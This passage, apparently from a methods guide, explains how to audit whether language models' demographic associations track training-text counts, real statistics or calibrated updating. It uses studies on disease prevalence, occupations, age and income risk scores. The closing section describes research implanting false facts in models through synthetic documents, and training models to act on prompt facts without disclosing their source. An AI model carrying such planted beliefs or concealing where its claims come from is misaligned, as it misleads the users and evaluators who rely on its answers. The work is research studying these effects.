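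In most real lists, *W* and *C* partly agree, because writers' choices partly follow the facts. If the auditor leaves *C* out of the equation, the slope for *W* includes some of *C*'s effect. For example, if the text frequency tends to rise by 0.9 points for each point of the real figure, the slope for *W* alone would be 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75, and 0.45 of that would come from the text.

Including *C* solves this problem only if *W* and *C* differ enough. If the correlation between *W* and *C* is *r*, the variance of the estimates of *b* and *c* is 1/(1 − *r*²) times what it would be if *W* and *C* were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.9, the auditor would need about five times as many items for the same precision. Looking for items on which *W* and *C* disagree is more efficient. One example is chief executives, whom Reddit users label "female" far more often than women's share of the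 job would suggest. The auditor should choose these items without looking at the model's answers.

A positive *b* means that the model learned something about the real figure that the count misses, such as a published statistic. It doesn't mean that the model has access to the world apart from text. The auditor can also add a term for public belief, using human ratings like those in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*.

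### Diseases in the Pile

*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) seems to have been the first study to collect all three kinds of figure for models whose whole training text is public. The models, from the Pythia and Mamba families, were trained only on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English documents.

For *C*, they counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared within 250 tokens (words or parts of words) of terms for six racial and ethnic groups, or for men, women and non-binary people. For *W*, they wanted each disease's prevalence (the share of each group that has it) in the United States, but found consistent official figures for only 15. For *M*, they put each disease and group into ten sentences, one of which stated that patients with the disease "are usually" members of the group in America. They then ranked the groups by the model's average score for the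 sentences.

One study compared rankings of demographic groups for each disease in pairs instead of fitting a regression. Kendall's tau between the models' rankings and real prevalence was close to zero at every model size, for both race and sex. The models' rankings were usually closer to the text counts, especially for sex, but the match was still weak for race. In the Pile, Indigenous people had the second-lowest count for 86 of the 89 diseases, but the models nearly always ranked Hispanic people second to last.

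In Cross-Care, the larger the model, the less closely its choice between men and women followed the counts. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* reports a similar trend for word sequences. That 2026 study compared Pythia models' next-word predictions with counts of five-word sequences in Wikipedia and found a correlation of 0.57 for a model with 70 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion. Larger models seem to depend less on simple counts, but in Cross-Care their choices were no closer to real prevalence.

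Chen and colleagues also published rankings for Meta's Llama 3 70B. Although its training text was not the Pile, its answers illustrate why an auditor needs items on which *W* and *C* agree as well as items on which they disagree. The table sorts the 15 diseases by which sex has the higher rate and which sex the Pile mentions more often with the disease.

| Higher real rate | More mentions in the Pile | Diseases | Llama 3 ranked women first |
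|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Women | 2 | 2 |
| Women | Men | 4 | 4 |
| Men | Men | 9 | 9 |
| Men | Women | 0 | – |

The real rates and the training text rank men and women differently for asthma, bronchitis, mental illness and perforated ulcers. Llama 3's ranking matches the real rates for all four, so an auditor who tested only those diseases would conclude that it had learned the real rates. But Llama 3 ranked women first for every disease, including the nine for which both the real rates and the text put men first.

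Llama 3 also ranked Asian people first and Hispanic people last for all 15 diseases. This pattern can't reflect anything the model learned about a particular disease. It may depend on how naturally each group's name fits the sentences, which would resemble the effect of odd wording that Kohankhaki and colleagues investigated. An auditor can remove such a preference by subtracting each group's average score across all the diseases. The remaining differences show whether the model links a group more strongly with some diseases than with others.

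### Rates of disease and shares of patients

Cross-Care's three rankings also measure different quantities. The real figures are rates within each group, while the Pile figures are raw counts, which tend to be higher for larger groups. The test sentences describe who the patients usually are, which depends on each group's share of patients. If a text mentioned every patient once, its counts would rank the groups differently from the rates, and so would the answers of a perfectly accurate model.

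The table shows the difference this makes for diabetes. The shares of patients are calculated from Chen and colleagues' rates and the census figures for each group's size listed in *Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024). These shares are approximate, partly because the survey adjusts its rates for age.

| Group | Share of the group with diabetes | Approximate share of patients | Share of mentions in the Pile |
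|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.6% | 50% | 48% |
| Black | 13.1% | 16% | 27% |
| Hispanic | 13.2% | 25% | 9% |
| Asian | 11.4% | 7% | 11% |
| Indigenous | 23.5% | 2% | 5% |

The Pile's ranking of the groups by how often they appear with diabetes is almost the reverse of their ranking by diabetes rate (tau = −0.8), but it is much closer to their ranking by share of patients (tau = +0.6). The Pile is therefore a better guide to who has diabetes than the published comparison suggests, although it pairs the disease with Black people too often and with Hispanic people too rarely. Llama 3's ranking has a tau of −0.6 with the rates and 0 with the shares of patients, so it looks less wrong when compared with shares, the better criterion, but is still inaccurate.

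The real figures contain some doubtful entries too. The rate of chronic kidney disease among Indigenous people is listed as 0, which is more likely a missing estimate than a true rate. The published ranking also puts women above men for diabetes, although the rates are 890 per 10,000 for women and 1,020 for men. With only two groups to rank, one such error changes a disease's tau from 1 to −1.

### The same diseases in four languages

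How common a disease is in the United States doesn't depend on the language of the question, so if a model's answer changes when the auditor translates the question, the disease's real prevalence can't explain the change. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to translate their sentences into Chinese, Spanish and French, had native speakers revise the translations, and tested models from several developers.

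The table shows results for three versions of Mistral 7B, a small language model. Each cell gives the number of diseases, out of 89, for which the model ranked Black people first and the number for which it ranked White people first.

| Language | Before post-training | Mistral's own tuned version | Version tuned on example answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 51 and 38 | 62 and 27 | 2 and 87 |
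| Chinese | 1 and 88 | 89 and 0 | 0 and 89 |
| Spanish | 51 and 38 | 82 and 7 | 47 and 42 |
| French | 0 and 89 | 0 and 89 | 0 and 89 |

These counts make the changes look larger than they are. Swapping the top two of six groups reverses only one of the 15 pairs, so the old and new rankings would still have a tau of 0.87. In English, Chinese and Spanish, the average tau between the original model's rankings and each tuned version's was at least 0.82. Tuning mostly changed which of two closely matched groups came first.

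Other models also varied by language. The Llama and Mistral models tended to rank women first in Chinese and men first in French. The Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured Asian people in English and Chinese but Black people in Spanish and French. Across these models and languages, the highest tau between the models' rankings and real prevalence was 0.33, and the median was −0.05.

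None of the post-training methods applied to Llama 2 70B brought its English rankings closer to real prevalence, though all of them moved those rankings towards women and away from Black people. Tuning on example answers or on preferences between answers barely changed the order of the racial groups. The order changed more in the chat version, which Meta had tuned with human feedback, and in a version trained further on medical text.

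Chen and colleagues suspect that the mix of pretraining text matters more than tuning, but they say they have no good explanation for the differences between languages. Testing their suspicion would require counts from Chinese, Spanish and French training text, but the Pile is in English.

For 18 diseases, Hansen and colleagues compared real prevalence and GPT-4's invented patients with counts from RedPajama, a public collection built to resemble the training text of Meta's first Llama model. Terms for Black people made up 46% of the racial terms near a disease name, while Black people make up 12% of the US population. GPT-4 often exaggerated the skew in the text, but it overrepresented Hispanic patients with tuberculosis even though the text underrepresented them. One possible explanation is that the model associates Hispanic people with poverty and poverty with tuberculosis. Counting how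 often the group and the disease appear together would miss this indirect link.

### Women, men and age

The comparison is simpler when the real difference is close to zero, because then the world can't explain an association in the model. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, *Nature*, 2025) uses the ages of working women and men. US census data since 2009 show no systematic age difference between them, and over the past decade the share of women in an occupation has not correlated with its median age.

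Women look younger than men online, according to a study of nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Among celebrities, whose real ages are public, women were 6.5 years younger than men in images from the film database IMDb and 3.3 years younger in those from Wikipedia. The photographs are accurate, since the people in them really were those ages. The skew comes from who appears in the pictures, which makes it a form of reporting bias.

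Guilbeault and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, to place 3,495 terms for kinds of people, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", on two scales. One scale ran from female to male and the other from young to old. A term's position depended on how close the model's internal representation of it was to representations of sentences such as "she is a girl" and "he is a boy", or of similar sentences about age. Terms with more male associations also tended to have older ones, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other models showed the same pattern.

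The researchers present this correlation as evidence about online text, but it was computed from a model's representations, not from a count of sentences, so it measures *M* directly and *C* only indirectly. The association is strong and doesn't match the census figures for occupations, although many of the terms aren't occupations. The correlation can't show whether the model strengthened or weakened the association in its training text.

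In another test, in June 2024, ChatGPT running GPT-4o mini wrote 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, half for applicants with women's names and half for applicants with men's. The researchers had matched the names for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age, but ChatGPT still made the women 1.6 years younger on average, with 0.9 years less experience. When it then scored the résumés, it rated older applicants higher, and age raised men's scores more than women's.

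Guilbeault and colleagues had no census figures for age by sex within each occupation, so they matched 867 occupations to five broad industries and compared the images with the census at that level. In sales, for instance, women were older than men in every census year examined, but younger in the images.

Five industries are too few for a useful regression. The 1.6-year gap in the résumés has no direct benchmark because it is a gap within occupations. Women could be younger than men in most occupations and still have the same average age overall if they tended to work in occupations with older workers. The lack of correlation between an occupation's share of women and its median age makes this unlikely as a general explanation, though particular occupations could still have a real gap.

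### When in training an association appears

An auditor with copies of a model from different training stages can fit the equation to each copy. A stage that shifts all the answers equally changes only *a*, while one that makes the answers follow the text more closely raises *c*.

Researchers have used a similar method within pretraining, the first stage of training, when the model learns from raw text. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) examined how small models learn to connect a word with the matching object in a description of a scene. In transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, counts of how often the word and object appeared together explained the early progress, but later improvements did not follow the counts. LSTMs, an older type of network, followed the counts more and more closely but learned little about the connection between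 word and object.

For occupations, the best evidence comes from the open OLMo models. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared the first OLMo 7B's gender associations for 220 occupations with US labour statistics and with Dolma, its pretraining text. They sampled 100,000 Dolma documents per occupation and counted male and female words in the sentences that mentioned it. They then had three versions of the model write over three million texts from neutral, positive and negative prompts, and kept the texts that contained words for only one sex.

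Women were less common in Dolma than in the labour statistics. Female words outnumbered male ones for only 28 of the 220 occupations, and homemakers had the highest female share, at 85%. Before post-training, women's share of the model's output correlated strongly with their share in Dolma but was even lower. The table shows women's share of each model version's texts minus their share in Dolma, in percentage points.

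| Sector | Before post-training | After tuning on example answers | After further tuning on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, physical and social sciences | −5 | +32 | +52 |
| Computing and mathematics | −6 | +18 | +47 |
| Healthcare practitioners | −13 | +19 | +37 |
| Cleaning | +3 | +11 | +29 |
| Construction | −7 | +5 | +10 |
| Installation and repair | −14 | −3 | +7 |

Tuning on example answers raised women's share in every sector shown. Tuning on preferences, in which the model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better, raised it again. The final model wrote about women too often in most occupations.

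Thaler and colleagues looked for the cause in the tuning data. In the example answers, 61% of the gendered associations were male and 39% female, which is more balanced than Dolma. In the preference data, male words were ahead by an average of 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Both results fit a shift toward women. But a model that copied either set would still write about more men than women, so the data don't explain why the final model wrote about more women than men. Part of the first jump may also come from the prompts, because the untuned model completed statements and the tuned ones answered questions.

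The OLMo 3 study by Gadhia and colleagues adds a third stage of post-training, which rewards correct answers to tasks that a program can check. Most of the shift towards women came with training on example answers. Whether the later stages added to it is much less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals for the three odds ratios, each compared with the model before post-training, overlap heavily (1.7 to 3.1, 1.7 to 4.7 and 2.1 to 4.6).

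Occupation mattered far more than the stage of training. Compared with artists, secretaries had 8.2 times the odds of being female characters, and carpenters had 0.006 times. Both studies suggest that most of the ordering of occupations comes from pretraining, while post-training raises the share of women in all of them. The same change in odds can produce unequal changes in percentage points. Tripling the odds raises a share of 5% to about 14%, but a share of 50% to 75%. This may partly explain why construction and repair changed least in the first OLMo.

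The studies found opposite results for the models before post-training, with the first OLMo writing about too few women and OLMo 3 about too many. The two models had different training text and different prompts. The prompt for OLMo 3 included a promise to fill in missing details such as the person's name, gender and ethnicity, while the first OLMo continued a sentence about someone at work. Gadhia and colleagues counted gendered words only in the example answers and not in the pretraining text, so they couldn't test whether the model had learned from that text to write about too many women.

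### What a count leaves out

The developers of the leading commercial models don't publish their training text, so most auditors have to count in a public collection instead. They can check how much the choice of collection matters by using two. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) took this approach, running a regression with counts from the model's own training text and then with counts from a different collection. The regression predicted the probabilities models gave to words from each word's frequency, the frequency of the five-word sequence it completed, and its closeness in meaning to the context. If *c* is about the same with two public collections, an auditor has some reason to think it would also be similar with the unpublished training text.

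A simple count also doesn't reflect what a passage claims. "It's a myth that all nurses are women" adds to the count for nurses and women just as "all nurses are women" does. Suppose 1,000 passages mention a religious minority near the word "terrorism". Of these, 500 report attacks by members of the minority, 300 criticise the stereotype and 200 describe attacks on the minority. Only half of the passages counted support the association.

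An auditor can take a random sample of a few hundred passages and have people classify each as asserting the link, denying it or doing neither. Discarding the denials would be a mistake, because the model also learned to predict those passages and may have picked up the pairing from them. The auditor can enter assertions and denials into the equation as separate counts and see how each relates to the model's answers.

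Counting programs make simpler mistakes too. In "The nurse told him to rest", a program that looks for gendered words in the same sentence would count a male nurse, even though "him" refers to someone else. In medical text, "white" often describes blood cells rather than race. Chen and colleagues tried software that could tell such uses apart, but it was too slow for a collection as large as the Pile. Hansen and colleagues add that writers tend not to mention a White person's race, which would lower the count for White patients regardless of how many there were.

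### When one measure is noisier than the other

Errors in *W* and *C* can reverse the conclusion if one measure has more error than the other. Suppose a model's answers still follow *M* = 10 + 0.3*W* + 0.5*C*, and across a long list of items *W* and *C* have the same variance and a correlation of 0.8. The table shows what the regression would estimate if random error made up a fifth of the variance in one of the measures.

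| Measure with random error | Estimate of *b* (world) | Estimate of *c* (text) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Text frequency | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Real figure | 0.18 | 0.60 |

When the text frequencies contain the error, the model seems to depend more on the real figures than on the text, although the opposite is true. For occupations, the error is more often in the text frequencies, because national labour statistics are fairly precise and counts of word pairs only crudely measure what a text conveys. An auditor would therefore tend to give the model too much credit for knowing the facts. For diseases, where the official figures are patchy, an auditor could make the opposite mistake.

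The auditor can estimate the error in *C* by counting separately in two random halves of the text, and the error in *W* by comparing surveys from neighbouring years. Comparing the halves would not reveal mistakes that affect both, such as counting "white blood cells". Choosing items for which *W* and *C* are unrelated, as in the four-item example, also helps. The same amount of error in *C* would then lower *c* from 0.5 to 0.4 and leave *b* at 0.3.

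### Changing the text and training again

Even with perfect measurements, *c* is based on a correlation. Public belief influences both the training text and the people who write example answers and rate the model's replies, so the frequency of a pairing in the text could predict the model's answers without causing them. To show that the pairings cause the association, researchers have to change the pairings in the text and retrain the model.

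*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test how training text affects a model without training one from scratch. The researcher starts with a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model, and selects test questions on which the model shows the behaviour of interest. The researcher then searches the next batch of training documents for relevant ones, such as those that mention a profession, and edits them, for example by swapping "he" and "she". Training resumes from the checkpoint on the edited batch. Comparing the result with a copy trained on the original batch shows the effect of the edits.

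In one experiment, the researchers tested how well a model works out whom a pronoun refers to. Models do this better when the pronoun's gender fits the stereotype of the person's profession. Building on an earlier experiment by Biderman and colleagues, the researchers swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned the professions. Their results across experiments support the view that which words appear together affects what a model learns. But changing the documents that their search methods identified did not fully account for the model's abilities or biases.

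Editing one batch may also understate the effect of the training text as a whole, because the model may already have learned the association from earlier text. Editing the whole collection would avoid this problem, but with billions of documents, only simple searches, such as for particular words, are practical.

A fuller experiment could settle the question for occupations. Researchers would take 60 occupations for which between 30% and 70% of the gendered mentions are female, and assign them at random to three sets of 20. They would edit the training text to raise the female share of mentions by 30 points for one set and lower it by 30 points for another. For the third set, they would make a similar number of edits unrelated to gender. They would leave statements of the real figures unchanged. If the *c* of 0.5 in the example were entirely causal, the model's answers should rise by about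 15 points for the first set and fall by about 15 for the second. If it came entirely from public belief affecting the answers in other ways, they should hardly change.

The researchers could also train a version with the original pronouns but false statistics, changing women's share of nurses from 87% to 60% in every document that gives it. The model's direct estimate might match the false figure while its stories still followed the pronouns. That would show that the two kinds of answer depend on different parts of the training text.

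Each version would need several training runs, because two models trained on the same text can differ by chance. Giving all the models the same post-training would show whether the edits still have an effect afterward. The experiment would be most practical with small models, but larger models seem to depend less on simple counts, so the size of the effect might be different for them.

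## Does the association change when the evidence does?

A model may correctly state that 87% of US nurses are women but still rely on a different association when it reasons about nurses. Retraining the model on edited text might reveal this mismatch, but few auditors can do that. They can still change the evidence in the question and check whether the answer changes as a calibrated belief would.

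| What the auditor changes | What a calibrated answer does | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| The direction of the question | Fits the model's other answers | Ask what share of nurses are women, then what share of women are nurses |
| The facts about a person | Moves as far as the facts warrant | Describe a nurse, then a nurse who is over six feet tall |
| The country, year or comparison group | Follows the real figures | Ask about the US, then about a country where most nurses are men |
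| The language, tone or political slant | Stays the same | Ask about US nurses in English, then in Spanish |

### Figures that fit together

Suppose that among 1,000 adults, half of them women, 10 are nurses and 9 of those are women. Then 90% of nurses are women, but only 9 of the 500 women, or 1.8%, are nurses. Bayes' rule connects the two figures:

*P*(nurse|woman) = *P*(woman|nurse) × *P*(nurse) / *P*(woman) = 0.90 × 0.01 / 0.50 = 1.8%

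The auditor can ask a model for all four figures in separate conversations. If the model gives 90%, 1% and 50% for three of them but 10% for the share of women who are nurses, its answers are inconsistent, because 10% of 500 women would be 50 nurses and the whole group has only 10. The model may be applying a strong association between women and nursing in both directions.

This test needs no criterion, so it also works for claims without published figures. But a model's answers can be consistent and still be wrong. For example, a model would pass if it estimated that half of nurses are women and that 1% of women are nurses.

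Estimates for subgroups should also add up to the estimate for the whole population, as in the carbon tax example. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) describes work by Wolf and colleagues that makes this comparison for people. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven recent models on a related problem. One kind of item included a source's track record and its report on a claim. Potash asked in separate prompts how likely the claim was, how likely the source was to be careful, and how likely the claim would be if the source were careful or careless. If a model put the chance that the source was careful at 70%, and the chance of the claim at 90% with a careful source and 50% with a careless one, its overall estimate for the claim should be 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%.

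The direct answers from GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Measured in log-odds, the gaps for Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 and Claude Haiku 5.5 were three to five times as large as GPT-6.1-Sol's. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings. GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording, so averaging over several wordings would remove much of the gap. Gemini's gaps were as large as GLM's on average, but many of them persisted in all three wordings.

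In every model, the least consistent answers were also the least accurate, with errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as those of the most consistent answers. This is partly automatic, since at least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong. An auditor can still treat a large inconsistency as a warning when there is no criterion to check the answers against. The items were invented cases with the evidence in the prompt, so the results don't show whether these models' figures for real groups are consistent with each other.

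Asking in separate conversations is a stricter test than asking in one, where a model can adjust each answer to match the last. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, use both methods and look for "Dutch books", sets of bets that are certain to lose money. For example, someone who gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance should be willing to pay $1.10 for two bets that together always return $1.

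### Facts about a particular person

Bayes' rule updates the odds of a claim by multiplying them by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A claim with a prior probability of 10% has odds of 1 to 9. Evidence that is nine times more likely if the claim is true raises the odds to 9 to 9, or 50%. A model would answer 90% if it ignored the prior and 10% if it ignored the evidence.

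*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) included this case in a set of problems about imperfect tests. One test detected 90% of true cases and gave a false alarm in 10% of the others. With base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%, the right answers were about 8%, 50% and 79%. Jhang calculated how far each model's answers rose with the base rate on the log-odds scale, where a slope of 1 is correct and 0 means that the answers did not change with the base rate. All the models, including GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3 8B, had slopes close to 1 and small errors.

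Problems written in ordinary prose were harder. When Jhang presented four such problems as stories and turned off step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3 8B was off by 30 percentage points on average and GPT-4o mini by 11, though this test covered very few problems and both models are small. Filbry and colleagues also found that models generally broke Bayes' rule without reasoning. Recent reasoning models calculated the exact answer in the study's simpler tasks and stayed consistent over ten or more pieces of evidence.

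Human answers are a weak standard for judging how a model should respond to changed evidence. In a classic problem, participants read a psychologist's description of Jack, a man drawn from a pool of 100 engineers and lawyers, and estimate the chance that he is an engineer. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of over 2,000 people, reports average answers of 52% when the pool had 30 engineers and 68% when it had 70. Nobody knows how strongly the description suggests an engineer, but it is the same both times, so if 52% was right for the first pool, the answer for the second should have been about 86%. An auditor can use the same design to test how a model responds to the base rate without knowing the correct answer for either pool.

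All these problems state the base rate. An audit of associations also has to test whether a model uses the figure it learned. Suppose that 1% of women and 14% of men are over six feet tall, and that nurses are typical in this respect. The probability that a US nurse of that height is a woman is

(0.87 × 0.01) / (0.87 × 0.01 + 0.13 × 0.14) ≈ 32%

A model that gives an 87% chance that a nurse is a woman, and still gives 87% when told the nurse is tall, has the right statistic but doesn't update it. The answer should stay at 87%, though, if the added fact is equally common among women and men. To test only the updating, the auditor can also ask the model for the height percentages and use the model's figures in the formula.

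*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares models' updates with those Bayes' rule predicts, and finds a higher correlation in larger and more capable models. A correlation doesn't measure the size of the updates, so an auditor should check that too. Repeating the test late in a conversation is also worthwhile, because *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates during games drifted away from Bayes' rule as the interaction went on.

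### Risk scores from census data

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) reports a larger test that uses data on real people. Its software package, folktexts, turns records from the American Community Survey into questions. In the main task, the model reads ten facts about a person, such as age and sex, and estimates the probability that the person earned more than $50,000. The test set had 160,000 people. If a model is calibrated, 30% of the people to whom it gives a 30% chance earned that much.

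Cruz and colleagues tested 17 models: eight base models, their instruction-tuned versions, and GPT-4o mini. They got each model's estimates about a person in the two ways described earlier, by reading the probabilities of lettered options and by asking for a probability directly. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the models' probabilities and the real rates.

| Model | Lettered options, before tuning | Lettered options, after tuning | Stated probability, before tuning | Stated probability, after tuning |
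|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 20 | 27 | 27 | 25 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25 | 32 | 14 | 23 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 17 | 21 | 13 | 11 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 17 | 16 | 7 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 | 21 | 36 | 16 |
| Yi 34B | 25 | 19 | 15 | 22 |
| Gemma 7B | 24 | 61 | 15 | 33 |
| Gemma 2B | 14 | 63 | 37 | 28 |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 24 | – | 5 |

With lettered options, the untuned models gave probabilities too close to 50%, while the tuned ones often gave probabilities near 0% or 100%. Cruz and colleagues conclude that tuning generally worsens the calibration of lettered answers and improves that of stated probabilities. On the income task, tuning worsened the calibration of lettered answers in six of the eight pairs, but improved that of stated probabilities in only four. There is stronger evidence that auditors should ask tuned models for a probability, since this reduced the error for eight of the nine.

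The models had learned something about income even though they were poorly calibrated. With lettered options, Llama 3 70B gave a random high earner a higher score than a random low earner 86% of the time, both before and after tuning. About 37% of the people in the test earned over $50,000, so a model that answered 37% for everyone would be perfectly calibrated without using the evidence. An auditor therefore has to check both calibration and how well the scores separate high earners from low earners.

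To test how the scores changed with evidence, Cruz and colleagues gave Mixtral 8x7B, before and after tuning, only each person's race and place of birth, then added facts two at a time. Race and birthplace are weak predictors of income, so a calibrated model should give cautious answers at first. Both versions were less confident with fewer facts, but the tuned version's scores were always far more spread out. Their standard deviation was 16 to 41 points, compared with 2 to 6 before tuning.

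Overall calibration can also hide errors about particular groups. The tuned versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B scored Black people an average of 17 and 13 points lower, respectively, than Asian people with the same real chance of a high income. The other models had smaller gaps, and some untuned ones scored Black people higher. All 17 models are now old, but an auditor can rerun the test on a current one.

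### When the answer should move, and when it shouldn't

Cruz and colleagues named the country and year in every prompt, because one set of scores can't be calibrated to two different populations. An auditor can test for the error Munton described by changing the place or date. Suppose women are 87% of nurses in one country and 40% in another, and a model answers 87% and 80%. The real figures differ by 47 points but the answers by only seven, so the model has probably applied the first country's figure to the second. The same comparison works for two different years if the share of women in an occupation changed between them.

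About 28% of US paramedics are women, a much higher share than among carpenters but lower than among all workers. A model's answer should therefore be that women are overrepresented among paramedics compared with carpenters and underrepresented compared with the whole workforce. As with Florida's over-65s, its estimate of the share should stay the same whichever comparison is used.

Translating a question shouldn't change the answer, but some models' rankings of who gets a disease differed between English, Chinese, Spanish and French. Every version of the question has to name the country, because a model could reasonably take a question in French to be about France.

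To test for political slant, the auditor can ask the same question in the style of a left-wing and a right-wing newspaper, or have the user mention a party. Neither version should add information about the subject. If one mentions a report that puts the share at 95%, a higher answer may be a reasonable response to that evidence. General instructions should be identical in both versions because they can also change answers, as the prompts meant to reduce exaggeration about political parties did.

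Another useful test is to give the model a number that carries no information. Jhang asked factual questions after mentioning a figure from a random number generator, either 1.5 times the true answer or the true answer divided by 1.5. On a scale where 0 means the figure had no effect and 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the two figures, Qwen3 8B scored about 0.95 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 0.04. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had low scores. An auditor who mentions an example percentage in a prompt could therefore shift a small model's answer a long way.

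### Links that the data don't support

A calibrated model should also not infer a link when the evidence shows none. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three tasks from psychology. About 100 people did each task, and nine models did each one about 100 times.

In the first task, participants read 39 statements about animals in two communities and chose which community a teammate would come from. The larger community had 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 and 4, so the proportion of good deeds was the same in both. The second task had the same design, but participants read good and bad news about two companies and chose which to invest in. In the third, participants read two stories and rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that two events were connected, with 4 labelled "uncertain".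 In one story, a colleague exchanges an unusual number of emails with the boss the day before the reader is refused a promotion.

| | Chose the smaller community | Chose the less-mentioned company | Average rating of the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues' neutral baseline | 50% | 50% | 4 |
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.34 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% | 5.89 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.24 |
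| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 66% | 5.12 |
| Average of nine models | 15% | 31% | 5.37 |

Mai and colleagues conclude that most of the models inferred links that weren't there, and did so more than people. The models' choices are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because 50% isn't the only reasonable baseline. Suppose someone starts with no idea how often each community behaves well. After 18 good deeds in 26, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the next deed is good at 19/28, or 67.9%. After 9 in 13, it is 10/15, or 66.7%. The next deed is slightly more likely to be good in the larger community, so a model that always chose the community with the higher chance would choose the larger one every time, without inferring any false link.

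A control experiment gives better evidence. Mai and colleagues lowered the larger community's record to 16 good deeds and 8 bad ones, which made the smaller community the better choice by the same calculation (66.7% against 65.4%). The four models tested chose the smaller one only 22% to 35% of the time. Preferring the larger community could still be reasonable for someone who firmly expected at the start that about half of all deeds are good, because the smaller sample would then shift their estimate less. Asking what percentage of each community's deeds were good would have been a more direct test.

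The baseline for the stories is also debatable. In the second story, the owners of three competing construction firms stay at the same guesthouse, and later all three raise their prices. That is some evidence of a deal, so a rating above 4 may be justified. But people who read the same stories gave lower ratings than most of the models did.

The models' ratings changed with the evidence. When Mai and colleagues changed the order of events so that the first couldn't have caused the second, four models' average ratings fell to about 2.6. When they added direct proof of a connection, the ratings rose to between 6.6 and 7. But three of the four models already gave ratings of about 6 to the original, ambiguous stories, so their ratings for a suggestive coincidence were almost as high as for proof. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the ratings across the nine models, but the average was still 11%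 above people's.

### What counts as a belief

A model could pass some of these tests and fail others, so it isn't obvious when an auditor can say that the model believes something. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for counting a representation as a belief. A representation here is a pattern in the model's internal activity that marks a sentence as true or false. Researchers try to read such patterns with a probe, a separate program trained on that activity.

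- **Accuracy.** The representation should mark sentences correctly on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** It should roughly obey the rules of logic and probability, and rephrasing a sentence shouldn't change the result.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading it should work across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use.** The model should rely on it when producing text. If researchers alter the representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" from true to false, the model should give worse advice about rain.

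Each condition comes in degrees, and none is enough alone. In earlier work, the two philosophers examined probes that could tell true sentences from false ones over 80% of the time. When they added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to 40–60%. They also warn that a probe may pick out what most Westerners believe instead of what is true, because the two coincide on the settled facts researchers test with. Auditors face the same ambiguity when they test a model's answers on settled facts.

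Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs in a model from its behaviour alone, so they wouldn't accept the tests in the table above as sufficient. But their standard is looser in one way, because they leave open whether a model's beliefs have to change correctly with new information, as calibrated beliefs must.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how deeply models believe false facts that researchers implant in them, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They checked whether the model used the fact in related tasks, whether it kept to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled its activity for true statements. Stating the fact in a prompt affected related tasks, but the model often gave the fact up when challenged. Editing the model's internal numbers worked poorly. Training on tens of thousands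 of invented documents that treated the fact as true often produced beliefs that passed all three tests, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

An auditor can apply the first two checks. A model that really uses the figure of 87% should estimate that about 130 of the 1,000 nurses at a US hospital are men, even if the question is how many lockers to put in the men's changing room. It should also keep the figure if the user just insists that it is wrong, but change it if the user supplies better data. Passing these checks doesn't prove that an association is true, however. The invented documents show that text alone can produce a false belief that holds up under questioning, so a false association learned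 from one-sided writing might pass them too.

Training a model to pass a test makes the result harder to interpret. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained small models to treat any fact in a marked part of the prompt as their own knowledge. They then rewarded the models for acting on the fact without mentioning where it came from. The models scored higher, but Sutradhar and Roger trust the scores less because the training targeted the behaviour they were measuring. The same problem would apply to a model tuned on a bias benchmark.

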